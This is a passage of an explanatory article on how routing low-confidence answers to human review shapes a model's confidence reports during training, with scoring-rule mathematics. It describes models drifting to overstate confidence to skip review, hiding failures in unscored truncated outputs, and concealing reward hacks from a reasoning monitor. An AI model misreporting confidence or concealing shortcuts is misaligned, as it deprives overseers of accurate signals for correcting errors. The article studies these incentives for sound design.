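# Incentives for honest confidence reports when low confidence sends a model's answer to human review

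## What happens when a model's stated confidence decides who checks its work

Language models can give a number for how likely an answer is to be correct, and some systems use that number to decide who checks the work. An answer with a low number goes to a human expert, who corrects it if it is wrong, and an answer with a high number goes through unchecked. *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Review*, the documentation for an AWS document-processing system, says that reviewers validate and correct the extracted information when the system's confidence falls below a set threshold. Researchers do something similar when training models. *OPV* (2025), which trains a model to find errors in long chains of reasoning, sends the most uncertain cases to human experts in each round and then trains on their annotations.

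In such a system, the model's stated confidence describes its answer and also decides whether an expert checks it. If the check can change the score used in training, then training can favour a confidence level because it leads to review or avoids it, whether or not that level is accurate. Stated confidence may then drift upward, so that the expert reviews fewer answers, or downward, so that the expert reviews more.

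### One pass through the loop

The model in training, which researchers call the *policy*, answers a question and gives a *stated confidence*, c, which is the probability from 0 to 1 that it reports for the answer being correct. Researchers can get this number simply by asking the model. *Shared Doubt* (2026), a paper on estimating confidence across languages, includes a prompt for a percentage from 0 (certainly incorrect) to 100 (absolutely correct).

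The system then applies a *review rule*, r(c), the probability that an expert reviews an answer with stated confidence c. The simplest rule sends every answer with c below a *review threshold*, t, to the expert, so r(c) = 1 below t and r(c) = 0 otherwise. A designer can also send a few high-confidence answers to review at random, which makes r(c) small but not zero above the threshold. AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* describes a service that offers human review of low-confidence predictions or of random samples. The service has been closed to new customers since July 30, 2026.

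In *review*, the expert checks the answer and, if it is wrong, tries to correct it. A deployed product may stop there. In training, the system then computes a reward, a number that scores the attempt, and an algorithm uses it to adjust the model. The *task reward* is the part that depends on whether the answer is correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes its most common form, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A designer can add a *confidence reward*, which depends on how well c matched the outcome.

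The running example uses a threshold of t = 0.8, so an expert reviews an answer with a stated confidence of 0.75 but not one at 0.85. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues used the same threshold in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, break each question into subtasks, answer each subtask and report a confidence from 0 to 1. The system flagged subtasks below 0.8 for human input, and the model then combined all the human and machine answers into a final one.

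A threshold of 0.8 also has a meaning in terms of cost, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out. Let p be the probability that the answer is correct. Leaving it alone costs, on average, (1 − p) times the cost of an error. Sending it to a person costs one review. Review is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

p < 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error).

A right-hand side of 0.8 means an error costs as much as five reviews. The derivation treats the reviewer's decision as the truth, so it assumes review corrects every error, which is generous to human experts. It also requires p, but the system has only the reported confidence c. If a model overstates every probability by 0.1, answers with p between 0.7 and 0.8 are reported at 0.8 or more and escape review, even though checking them would have been worth the money. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the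 expected cost rises with the size of a constant bias like this one, whether the model overstates or understates its confidence.

### Why overseers want to check only some answers

Expert time is scarce, and models produce a lot to check. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validation as a new bottleneck in science, as AI agents begin to generate more ideas than people can easily test. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, similarly argue that AI outputs are getting longer and more complex, and that human evaluation of them is growing expensive and inconsistent. If a model can flag its own likely mistakes, experts can check only those. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a paper on labelling historical documents, calls this the dominant way of combining language models with human labellers. It cites earlier work that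 cut costs by 50% to 96% by having people relabel only the least confident items.

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) shows how much a good confidence signal can reduce errors among the predictions that skip human review. The model labeled each pixel in photographs of the retina as blood vessel or background. Maganti ran it on six flipped and rotated copies of each image and measured how much the predictions for each pixel disagreed. One rule referred the most uncertain quarter of each image's pixels to a hypothetical human reviewer. The error rate was 6.40% over all pixels and 1.31% over the pixels that the rule accepted, a reduction of 79.5%. A second rule prioritized pixels that were both unstable across the copies and close to a fifty-fifty call. It referred only 12.1% of pixels and reduced the error rate by 55.1%, which is a larger reduction per referral.

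These percentages compare accepted pixels with all pixels, so they do not directly give the share of errors that a reviewer would see. The same figures imply that when a quarter of the pixels are referred, that quarter contains about 85% of all the errors. Referring a quarter of the pixels at random would catch about 25% of the errors and leave the error rate on the accepted pixels unchanged.

The result comes from only 20 test images, and no human reviewer took part. The exact figures are also somewhat uncertain, because another table in the paper gives a best reduction of 75.4% with 30% of pixels referred, which is hard to reconcile with 79.5% at 25%. Referral also cannot catch an error that the model makes with high confidence, such as Maganti's example of a thin vessel labeled as background.

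The gains have been smaller with real people as reviewers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind and tested it on 1,918 sentences. They sampled its verdict 50 times per sentence and used the agreement among the samples as its confidence. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the human verdicts for those sentences raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

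Later studies on a wider range of tasks found less benefit. Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 percentage points from routing whole questions by confidence (69.3% against 68.9% for the AI alone), partly because the model's confidence was much the same on right and wrong answers. Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations. Even when they chose the best routing policy for each one after seeing the results, routing was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two sources alone. There was room for improvement, since a perfect router between people and one of the models would have reached 78.0% accuracy, against 65.3% for that model alone. The scheme's success is therefore limited by the quality of the confidence signal and by the expert's performance on the cases that signal selects.

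Maganti and Jain and colleagues used confidences that software computed from repeated outputs. The model itself writes a stated confidence as part of its output, so training acts on that number the same way it acts on the answer.

### What an incentive is for a trained model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the cycle for language models: the policy, which is the model being trained, generates responses to a set of prompts, a second model scores them, and an optimizer uses the scores to adjust the policy's weights, the numerical settings that determine its output. If a correct answer is available, a program can do the scoring instead. In the basic method, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, each response counts toward the update in proportion to its reward, so training favors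 responses with higher rewards.

Suppose the policy answers a question eight times during training, and its answers to questions of this kind are right 70% of the time. It reports a confidence of 0.7 in four of the outputs and 0.85 in the other four. If the reward averages 0.5 for the outputs at 0.7 and 0.6 for those at 0.85, the update makes 0.85 more likely relative to 0.7 on similar questions. Over thousands of updates, 0.85 can become the usual report. The 0.1 gap in average reward is the incentive. This can happen without the model intending it, as long as the policy sometimes produces the higher-reward report for training to reinforce.

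The 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues at length that, for algorithms of this type, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and a model that has earned a lot of reward need not have reward as its goal. The essay says some agents may come to pursue reward for its own sake, but not by default. Confidence reports can mostly be analyzed without settling whether a model aims at reward, because a model that does and a model with no aims at all will both drift toward reporting 0.85 if that earned more reward in training. Phrases such as "avoiding review" or "attracting review" are shorthand for this drift.

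### Calibrated reports and honest ones

The *true probability of correctness*, p, is how often answers of this kind by this model are correct, given what the model can detect about them. Any one answer is already right or wrong, but Damani and colleagues note that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about which, and p is defined for such a predictor. A report is honest when c = p.

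A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is a weaker condition than honesty, and the running example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on half of its questions and 65% of the time on the other half, and can tell the two halves apart. It is right 80% of the time overall, so it is perfectly calibrated if it states 0.8 for every answer, but then no answer falls below the threshold and the expert sees none of them. If it states p instead, half of the answers go to the expert, including seven of every eight mistakes.

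Shi and colleagues found that, in practice, better-calibrated confidence did not necessarily help identify more errors. To test how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, they measured the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. Among the models they tested, one from Anthropic's Sonnet family scored 0.73 and one from Google's Gemini family scored 0.68.

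### Why a report comes out wrong

Some confidence reports are wrong because the model doesn't know how accurate it is. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated how accurate eight language models "believed" they were from how often they passed a decision to a human. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimated belief averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loan approvals and overestimated it by as much as 27 on spotting toxic comments. Errors in both directions look more like poor self-knowledge than a consistent bias caused by a reward, but these data aren't enough to tell, because all the models had already been through some kind of training.

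Other reports are wrong because honest ones earned a lower reward. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes earlier work on reward models, which score responses during training. These often gave higher scores to confident responses whether or not they were correct, and the models trained on those scores became overconfident. Better estimates of their own accuracy would not fix this, because even a model with perfect estimates would still score higher by sounding sure.

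A reward can also fail to encourage honesty without penalizing it. When a model is rewarded only for task performance, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and Damani and colleagues point out that declining to answer gets no more than a wrong answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-8B was trained on correctness alone, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became overconfident even on wrong answers.

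When a model's confidence report also decides what happens next, it can be hard to tell whether inflated confidence comes from incentives or misjudgment. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models an AI agent that reports its confidence to a user, who then either delegates the task or does it herself. The agent gains from engagement or revenue rather than from informing the user, so it can have reason to distort its report. When the researchers put a language model in the agent's role, it severely inflated its confidence in nearly every state of the game. They suggest that the model underestimated how likely the user was to delegate anyway and how secure its own reputation was. If so, misjudgment added to the inflation caused by the incentive.

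Better information helps with the first cause, but the second calls for a different reward, and review makes it harder to fix. If the system always learned whether the answer was right, and review had no other effect on the reward, a proper scoring rule would be enough. Such a rule scores a stated probability so that the expected score is highest when the model states the true probability. But review can leave the unreviewed answers without a verdict, and a corrected answer may itself earn the model reward. Suppose R(c, p) is the average total reward, including all the effects of review, for reporting c on answers whose true probability of being right is p. The goal is an *incentive-compatible* reward, meaning that for every value of p, R(p, p) is at least as large as R(c, p) for every other report c. In the running example, a model with p = 0.7 must earn at least as much by saying 0.7 and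 going to the expert as by saying 0.85 and going through unchecked.

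## How review changes what the model earns, and which way its reports shift

Whether a model with p = 0.7 earns more by going to the expert or by going through unchecked depends on two averages. Let u(p) be the average task reward for an unreviewed answer whose probability of being correct is p, and let v(p) be the average for a reviewed one. If there is no confidence reward, the average total for reporting c is

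R(c, p) = u(p) − r(c) × [u(p) − v(p)].

The stated confidence c appears only inside r(c), so it affects the reward only by changing the chance of review. The formula has no term that rewards a c close to p. The bracket is the gain from avoiding review. When it is positive, the best report is the one that makes review least likely, and when it is negative, the one that makes review most likely. When it is zero, every report earns the same, so training neither penalizes nor favors honesty.

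With the threshold at 0.8, review depends only on whether the report is above or below 0.8, so a model that gains from avoiding review gains as much by reporting 0.81 as by reporting 0.99. Random audits weaken the incentive to report high confidence but don't reverse it. If the system also reviews a tenth of the high-confidence answers, a high report still avoids review 90% of the time, so 90% of the gain remains.

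The table gives the averages for three simple ways of rewarding answers.

| What the pipeline does | Unreviewed answer earns | Reviewed answer earns | Gain from avoiding review | Direction of the pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts unreviewed answers as correct | 1 | p | 1 − p | Up |
| Gives credit for the corrected text | p | 1 | −(1 − p) | Down |
| Gives unreviewed answers a flat reward | 0.6 | p | 0.6 − p | Up when p is below 0.6, down when p is above 0.6 |

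### Accepting unreviewed answers as correct

Suppose the pipeline treats every unreviewed answer as correct and scores a reviewed answer on the model's original text. If the model honestly reports 0.7 for an answer with p = 0.7 and an expert checks it, the answer earns 0.7 on average. If the model reports 0.85 instead, the answer skips review and earns 1, a gain of 0.3. For an answer with p = 0.3, reporting 0.85 gains 0.7. Answers with p above 0.8 skip review anyway and gain nothing from a higher report. The incentive to exaggerate is therefore strongest for the answers that most need checking. Larger reward gaps produce larger updates, so, other things equal, the worst answers stop being reviewed soonest, provided the model sometimes reports high confidence in them to begin with.

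Few pipelines accept every answer that skips review. More often, an automatic scorer, such as a reward model, grades those answers and accepts some of the wrong ones because they are fluent. If it accepts every right answer and a fraction a of the wrong ones, an unreviewed answer earns p + a(1 − p), and the gain from avoiding review is a(1 − p). If the scorer accepts 40% of wrong answers, the gain is 40% of the one in the table.

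Reward models are biased toward confident responses, which pushes reports up even without a review step. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) isolated this bias by attaching different confidence scores to identical responses. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the original dataset marked the response as the better or the worse of its pair. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) studied confidence expressed in words and found that plain statements got the highest average reward (4.03), followed by statements with expressions of certainty (0.82) and statements with hedges (−1.86). Human raters were also biased against hedging, but showed no preference for expressions of certainty. That pattern would mainly discourage the admissions of doubt that a review system relies on.

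Other scorers lean the opposite way. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset of preferences about responses to images, in which GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, had supplied the ratings. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. So a designer can't assume that an automatic judge rewards confidence, and has to test the particular judge. (Hedged wording is also not the same thing as a low stated probability.)

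The doubt that models express unprompted is a poor guide to their errors. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge, so a system that sent only hedged answers to review would have missed three quarters of the mistakes. Hedging scored 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where guessing scores 0.5. This was worse than the stated confidences that Shi and colleagues measured. These results don't show that training rewards caused models to leave out hedges.

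Human approval can reward a model in the same way a lenient scorer does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that as people supervise AI agents less carefully, their approvals become a worse signal. If a developer treats those approvals as successes, training can favor confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. The paper argues that this feedback loop is likely but does not measure it.

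Checking can also distort the answer itself. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, use an economic model of a company that wants its AI to look as reliable on a user's topic as advertised, although the AI is less reliable there. The company's objective doesn't penalize checks directly, but they hurt the company on average because a less reliable AI's answers tend to be farther from the truth. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company's best policy is to move some answers toward what the user already believes. The company's goal is reputation rather than task reward, so the result doesn't carry over directly to training. But it suggests that a review rule based on some other feature of the output, such as how unusual an answer looks, could distort that feature in the same way.

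### Giving credit for the corrected text

If the reward depends on the final text, after the expert has fixed any mistakes, a reviewed answer earns 1 when the expert is perfect, and an unreviewed one earns p on average. The model then gains from review whenever p is below 1, so it has an incentive to report less confidence than it has. With p = 0.95, an honest report skips review and earns 0.95 on average, but a report of 0.75 triggers review and earns 1.

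The incentive to understate confidence is weaker than the incentive to exaggerate it. An honest model keeps an answer out of the queue only when p is at least 0.8, so understating confidence gains at most 0.2 on any such answer. Under automatic acceptance, exaggeration gains more than 0.2 on every answer that belongs in the queue. A small, steady incentive to understate can still shift reports over a long training run, because nothing in the task reward opposes it unless the designer adds a penalty for review.

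Any pipeline that scores only the finished product gives the model credit for human work that went into it. For example, if the model in Xu and colleagues' system were trained on whether its final answer was right, it would be rewarded for the human answers to subtasks as well as its own.

Real experts also make mistakes, which changes the claim that asking always pays. Ye (2026), in *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, studies an analyst whose report passes through a series of reviewers, and describes the reviewers with two numbers. *Preservation* is the chance that a correct first report leads to a correct final one, and *repair* is the chance that a mistaken first report does. Applied to a model's answer, a reviewed answer earns

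p × preservation + (1 − p) × repair.

With preservation of 0.95 and repair of 0.6, the model benefits from asking for review only when p is below about 0.92. Above that level, the expert is more likely to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one.

Ye also considers rewarding the model based on whether the final report agrees with the first one. With a perfect reviewer, a model rewarded this way earns p on reviewed answers, as in the first row of the table. Whether training scores the original answer or the corrected one therefore determines much of how much the model gains from review, and it also affects how strongly training rewards effort on the first draft.

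A pipeline can combine a lenient scorer with credit for corrections. Let a again be the fraction of wrong answers that the automatic scorer accepts, and let b be the fraction of wrong answers that earn credit after review because the expert repaired them. If right answers always earn 1, the gain from avoiding review is

(a − b) × (1 − p).

The model's confidence reports drift up if the scorer accepts wrong answers more often than the expert repairs them, and down if the expert repairs them more often. For example, if the scorer accepts 40% of wrong answers (a = 0.4) and the expert repairs 60% (b = 0.6), reports drift down. If the questions then get harder and the expert can repair only 30%, reports start to drift up, even though the reward hasn't changed. The direction of drift early in training may therefore reverse later.

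### Giving unreviewed answers a flat reward

In the third row, every unreviewed answer earns 0.6, whether or not it is right. A model with p = 0.95 earns 0.6 by reporting honestly and skipping review, but 0.95 by reporting 0.75 and having the expert check the answer. A model with p = 0.3 earns 0.3 by reporting honestly, but 0.6 by reporting 0.85. The model therefore understates its confidence on easy cases to get review and overstates it on hard ones to avoid review. The honest report puts the answer on the more rewarding side of the threshold only when p is between 0.6 and 0.8.

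A designer who drops unreviewed answers from training, because nobody knows whether they are right, creates this payoff without choosing any such number. Many algorithms subtract an average reward, called a baseline, from each reward before they update the model, so answers that earn more than the baseline become more likely and answers that earn less become less likely. A dropped answer causes no update, and neither does an answer that earns exactly the baseline. If the baseline is the average reward of the reviewed answers, and that average is 0.6, dropping an answer has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0.6.

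Researchers have run close analogues of this experiment with answers that exceed a length limit. A response that the system cuts off before its final answer has no meaningful verdict, so some training recipes drop it. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares three ways of handling such responses in training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The algorithm samples 16 responses to each question and compares each reward with an average for that question. Suppose the system cuts off 6 of the 16, and 6 of the other 10 are right:

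- If cut-off responses count as wrong, each of them earns 0.
- If they count as wrong in the average but cause no update themselves, each effectively earns that average, 6/16, or about 0.38.
- If the algorithm leaves them out of both the average and the update, each effectively earns 6/10, or 0.6.

The problem grew worse as the effective reward for cut-off responses increased. When the algorithm left these responses out entirely, their share rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell, even as accuracy on the finished responses improved. The researchers described this as an apparent form of reward hacking, in which the model raises its reward without doing the task better. The intermediate method gave intermediate results. In a later test, the limit was 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and responses rarely reached it. The model trained by leaving out cut-off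 responses was no more accurate than the others in that test.

This is good evidence that models can learn to move failures into the unscored part of the data. It differs from confidence reporting because running past a length limit isn't a report about confidence, and because the baseline was averaged separately for each question. The incentive was therefore to hide worse attempts at the same question. A baseline averaged over many questions would instead produce the pattern in the table, with hard questions hidden and easy ones sent to review.

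Other studies of the same technique report mixed results. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, found that response length grew faster when they dropped more of the cut-off responses, and that dropping 30% had about as much effect as dropping all. But their method was meant to encourage long outputs, so longer responses were not in themselves a sign of hiding. *Part I* (2025) also reports longer responses with a limit of 20,000 tokens, but it reports substantial benefits from dropping cut-off responses when the limit was 8,000.

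There are good reasons to drop unscored answers. *DAPO* (2025) points out that a length penalty can punish sound reasoning, and reports that removing cut-off responses made training more stable and improved performance. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), dropping them helped in the first stage of training, when the limit was about 8,000 tokens, but hurt in the last, when it was about 32,000. This may be because a short limit cuts off many responses that would have been right, while most responses that reach a long limit are failing anyway. By the same reasoning, dropping unreviewed answers is safest when the model has little influence over which answers go unreviewed, and a confidence threshold gives it a great deal of influence.

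### What reaches the reviewer, and what later training learns from

Suppose that in a batch of 1,000 answers, 400 have p = 0.95, 300 have p = 0.7 and 300 have p = 0.3, so about 320 are wrong. The next table shows how far the queues can diverge for this batch, assuming that reports have shifted as far as the reward favors and that the expert catches and corrects every error in the queue.

| Reports | Answers in the queue | Errors the expert corrects | Errors that get through |
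|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 600 | 300 | 20 |
| After training that accepts unreviewed answers | 0 | 0 | 320 |
| After training that credits corrected text | 1,000 | 320 | 0 |
| After training with a flat reward of 0.6 | 700 | 110 | 210 |

When the pipeline accepts answers without review, the review queue empties and reviewers stop supplying corrections. If developers reuse accepted answers as training examples, the errors carry over into later training. With inflated reports, 32% of accepted answers are wrong, compared with 5% if reports were honest. The emptying queue can look like progress, because a model that needed less help would also send fewer answers to review.

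Crediting corrected text gives the cleanest data, but the expert reviews 400 extra answers to find 20 extra errors. That is 20 reviews per error in a system whose threshold implies that catching an error is worth five reviews. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju note that an agent that always passes its work to a person never reduces the workload it was meant to replace. Because every report is now low, the reports may also no longer show which answers are most doubtful, which matters if the expert has time for only 600 reviews. Choosing 600 at random would catch about 192 errors, compared with 300 under honest reporting.

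The damage from the flat reward is the most misleading. The expert does more work than under honest reporting but corrects only about a third as many errors. A random selection of 700 answers would contain about 224 errors, twice as many as this queue. The expert's records would show the model to be right 84% of the time, but only 30% of the answers that skipped review are right. A designer who relied on those records might lower the threshold and review even less. Later training data would include many confirmations of easy answers but no corrections for the hardest group. The average training reward would have risen from 0.54 to 0.77, while the share of correct final answers would have fallen from 98% to 79%.

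### When a penalty made a disclosure dry up

A low confidence report is a kind of disclosure, because it shows the overseer where to look. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways of getting a high score without properly doing the task, accidentally fell on the model's written reasoning. The run therefore penalized a different kind of disclosure, one about shortcuts rather than confidence.

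Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

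If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while those the model discussed fell by only about a tenth. Most of the drop in hacking-related words would then come from the model writing less about hacking, rather than from it discussing fewer shortcuts. Anyone who monitored the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behavior got somewhat worse.

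Google also looked at a comparable run after removing visibility of the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline. The evidence is still limited to one comparison and one small run that was not part of any production model.

A penalty on low confidence might produce concealment more easily than the penalty on shortcuts did. A model can respond to a penalty on shortcuts by taking fewer of them, but it can't choose to be right on a question that is beyond its ability. When low confidence reduces its reward, reporting higher confidence is often the only response available.

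The direction of the shift may also depend on what a model has learned about its scorer. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes an experiment that used synthetic documents to make a model believe either that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while the company's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. The honesty of a version from late in reinforcement learning depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. If confidence reports behave similarly, they could shift when a model learns of a new review policy, before further training rewards the change.

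## Scoring rules that make the true probability the best report

In the payoffs described so far, the stated confidence c mattered only through the chance of review, and nothing rewarded a c close to p. A confidence reward can supply the missing term. It takes the form of a *scoring rule*, which pays S(c, 1) if the model reports c and the answer is right, and S(c, 0) if the answer is wrong. The average score for reporting c is then

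p × S(c, 1) + (1 − p) × S(c, 0).

The rule is *proper* if, for every p, no report earns more than c = p. It is *strictly proper* if every other report earns less. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the idea to Good in 1952 and the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

A proper scoring rule may still give no incentive for honesty. If every report gets the same score, the rule is proper because no report beats the honest one, but dishonest reports do just as well. The zero-one score, which gives 1 point when the outcome reported as more likely occurs, is only a little better. For an answer with p = 0.6, every report above 0.5 scores 0.6 on average, so reporting 0.99 scores as well as reporting 0.6.

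### The Brier score

Brier proposed the best-known strictly proper rule in 1950, for weather forecasts. The Brier score is the squared gap between the report and the outcome, and a designer uses it as a reward by putting a minus sign in front. A right answer costs (1 − c)² and a wrong one costs c². The average cost is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p − 2pc + c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The first part of the result, p(1 − p), doesn't depend on the report. It is the penalty due to uncertainty, which applies even to an honest model. The second part is the added penalty for misreporting. It is zero when c = p and positive everywhere else, so the rule is strictly proper. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, call the first part the entropy and the second the discrepancy, and every proper rule splits in the same way.

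For an answer with p = 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 if the model reports 0.6 and 0.25 if it reports 0.7. Reporting 0.85, which would get the answer past a review threshold of 0.8, raises the average penalty to 0.3025.

The Brier reward is also higher when a model's confidence separates its good answers from its bad ones. The earlier model is right 95% of the time on half of its questions and 65% on the rest. Always reporting 0.8 gives it an average penalty of 0.16, while reporting 0.95 on the first half and 0.65 on the second lowers the penalty to 0.1375, even though both ways of reporting are calibrated.

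### A logarithmic score works and a linear one doesn't

The logarithmic score pays ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. As c rises, the average score changes at the rate

p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c) = (p − c) / [c(1 − c)].

This is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above it, so the score peaks at the honest report.

A linear score, which gives c for a right answer and 1 − c for a wrong one, encourages extreme reports, even though it rewards confidence when the answer is right. With p = 0.6, the average score is 0.6c + 0.4(1 − c) = 0.4 + 0.2c, which is highest at c = 1. For any p below 0.5, the average is highest at c = 0. Gneiting and Raftery likewise call the linear score for forecasts of continuous quantities improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

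| Report when p = 0.6 | Brier reward | Logarithmic score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.600 | −∞ | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | −0.250 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 (honest) | −0.240 | −0.673 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | −0.250 | −0.696 | 0.54 |
| 0.85 | −0.303 | −0.856 | 0.57 |
| 1 | −0.400 | −∞ | 0.60 |

Under the linear score, a model would report 1 for every answer with p above 0.5. A review threshold of 0.8 would then behave like a threshold of 0.5, and answers that are wrong 40% of the time would skip the expert.

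The infinities in the table are a practical drawback of the logarithmic score. One wrong answer at a stated confidence of 1 scores minus infinity, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. A designer who trains on the logarithmic score therefore has to cap the reports or the penalty.

### Tangents to a convex curve

Under any proper rule, the average score for a fixed report c, plotted against p, is a straight line from S(c, 0) at p = 0 to S(c, 1) at p = 1. Choosing a report therefore means choosing a line, and the model's average score is the height of that line at its own p.

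The curve G(p) shows the average score of an honest model. Honesty is optimal only if the line for each report c is a tangent from below, touching the curve at p = c and lying on or below it everywhere else. Only a convex curve, one that bends upward like a bowl, has such a tangent at every point.

*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives a short proof that honesty is always optimal exactly when the lines are tangents to a convex curve G, the expected score from honest reporting. If the lines are tangents to such a curve, none rises above it, so no report beats the honest one. Conversely, if honesty is always optimal, G is at every point the highest of a family of straight lines, and the maximum of such a family is always convex. The result goes back to McCarthy (1956) and Savage (1971), and Gneiting and Raftery extended it to forecasts of almost any kind. The rule is strictly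 proper if the curve bends everywhere, but if part of the curve is straight, all reports in that stretch share one line and earn the same score.

Any convex curve therefore gives a rule:

S(c, 1) = G(c) + (1 − c)G′(c) and S(c, 0) = G(c) − cG′(c),

where G′ is the slope. For the Brier reward, G(p) = −p(1 − p). The tangent at 0.6 is −0.36 + 0.2p, which has a height of −0.24 at p = 0.6. The tangent at 0.85 is −0.7225 + 0.7p, and at p = 0.6 it has fallen to −0.3025, as in the table.

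The linear score fails even though the honest model's curve, p² + (1 − p)², is convex, because the lines cut through the curve instead of being tangent to it. At p = 0.6, the curve is at 0.52 but the line for a report of 1 is at 0.6, so reporting 1 gives a higher expected score than reporting 0.6.

### The whole payoff has to pass

Training responds to the total reward, R(c, p), not just the confidence reward. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, prove that the tangent condition applies to any payoff that is a straight-line function of what the reporter privately knows, wherever the payoff comes from. The review payoffs above are all straight-line functions of p, so the total reward must satisfy the tangent condition, and a proper confidence term doesn't guarantee that it will.

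Suppose a pipeline accepts unreviewed answers as correct, reviews answers reported with confidence below 0.8, and adds a Brier reward based on a verdict that every answer later receives. If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being correct, an honest report of 0.6 earns an expected 0.6 for the task and −0.24 for confidence, or 0.36 in total. A report of 0.8 earns 1 for the task and an expected −0.28 for confidence, or 0.72 in total. Misreporting therefore raises the expected task reward by 0.4 and lowers the expected confidence reward by 0.04.

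Multiplying the Brier reward by 10 would make the two reports equally good for this answer, but an answer with p = 0.7 needs a factor of 30, and one with p = 0.79 needs 2,100. No finite factor is enough for every answer. Honest reporting is always optimal only if the honest model's expected total is a convex function of p, and a convex function can't jump between 0 and 1. This total jumps by 0.2 as p crosses 0.8. Just below that threshold, a tiny misreport gains the full jump, while any proper score lowers the expected reward by almost nothing.

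Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, derives the general remedy for a reporter with a stake in the decision: start from a proper score and subtract whatever the decision itself pays. In this pipeline, that means taking back the 1 point from every unreviewed answer that proves wrong. The task reward then averages p with or without review. Adding p to every line and to the curve leaves the tangents as tangents, so the total is strictly proper. (For the same reason, an ordinary reward for correct answers doesn't disturb the report on a given answer, although the choice of answer raises further problems.)

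The repaired confidence term would fail if a designer tested it alone. It includes a deduction that applies only above the threshold, so a model with p = 0.85 would lose 0.2775 on that term by reporting honestly and only 0.1311 by reporting 0.79. In the total reward, the task reward exactly offsets the deduction. Checking only whether the confidence term is proper can therefore lead a designer to accept a total reward that favors misreporting or reject one that favors honesty.

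Some consequences of review need no correction. Suppose the model's losses match the overseer's, and an error is as bad as five reviews. The payoff lines with and without review cross at p = 0.8, as before, and the higher of the two at each point forms a convex curve with a corner there. At p = 0.6, the expected loss from skipping review equals two reviews, so an honest report, which leads to only one, is best. This payoff is proper but not strictly proper, since any report below 0.8 would do equally well.

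### A bet at every threshold

Dawid and Musio, like Chen and Waggoner, show that almost any decision problem yields a proper rule when the reporter states a probability and receives the payoff of the decision that is best at that probability. Conversely, every proper rule for a yes/no event is a mixture of simple decisions, each with its own threshold, and this result is more useful for design.

A ticket that pays 1 if the answer is right, and nothing otherwise, is worth p on average, where p is the probability that the answer is right. Buying it at price q gains p − q on average. When p = 0.6, a ticket priced at 0.5 gains 0.1 and one priced at 0.8 loses 0.2. A report of c can be treated as an order to buy the tickets at every price below c. Reporting p then buys every ticket priced below its average value and no others. Reporting more than p adds tickets that lose money on average, and reporting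 less leaves out some that would gain.

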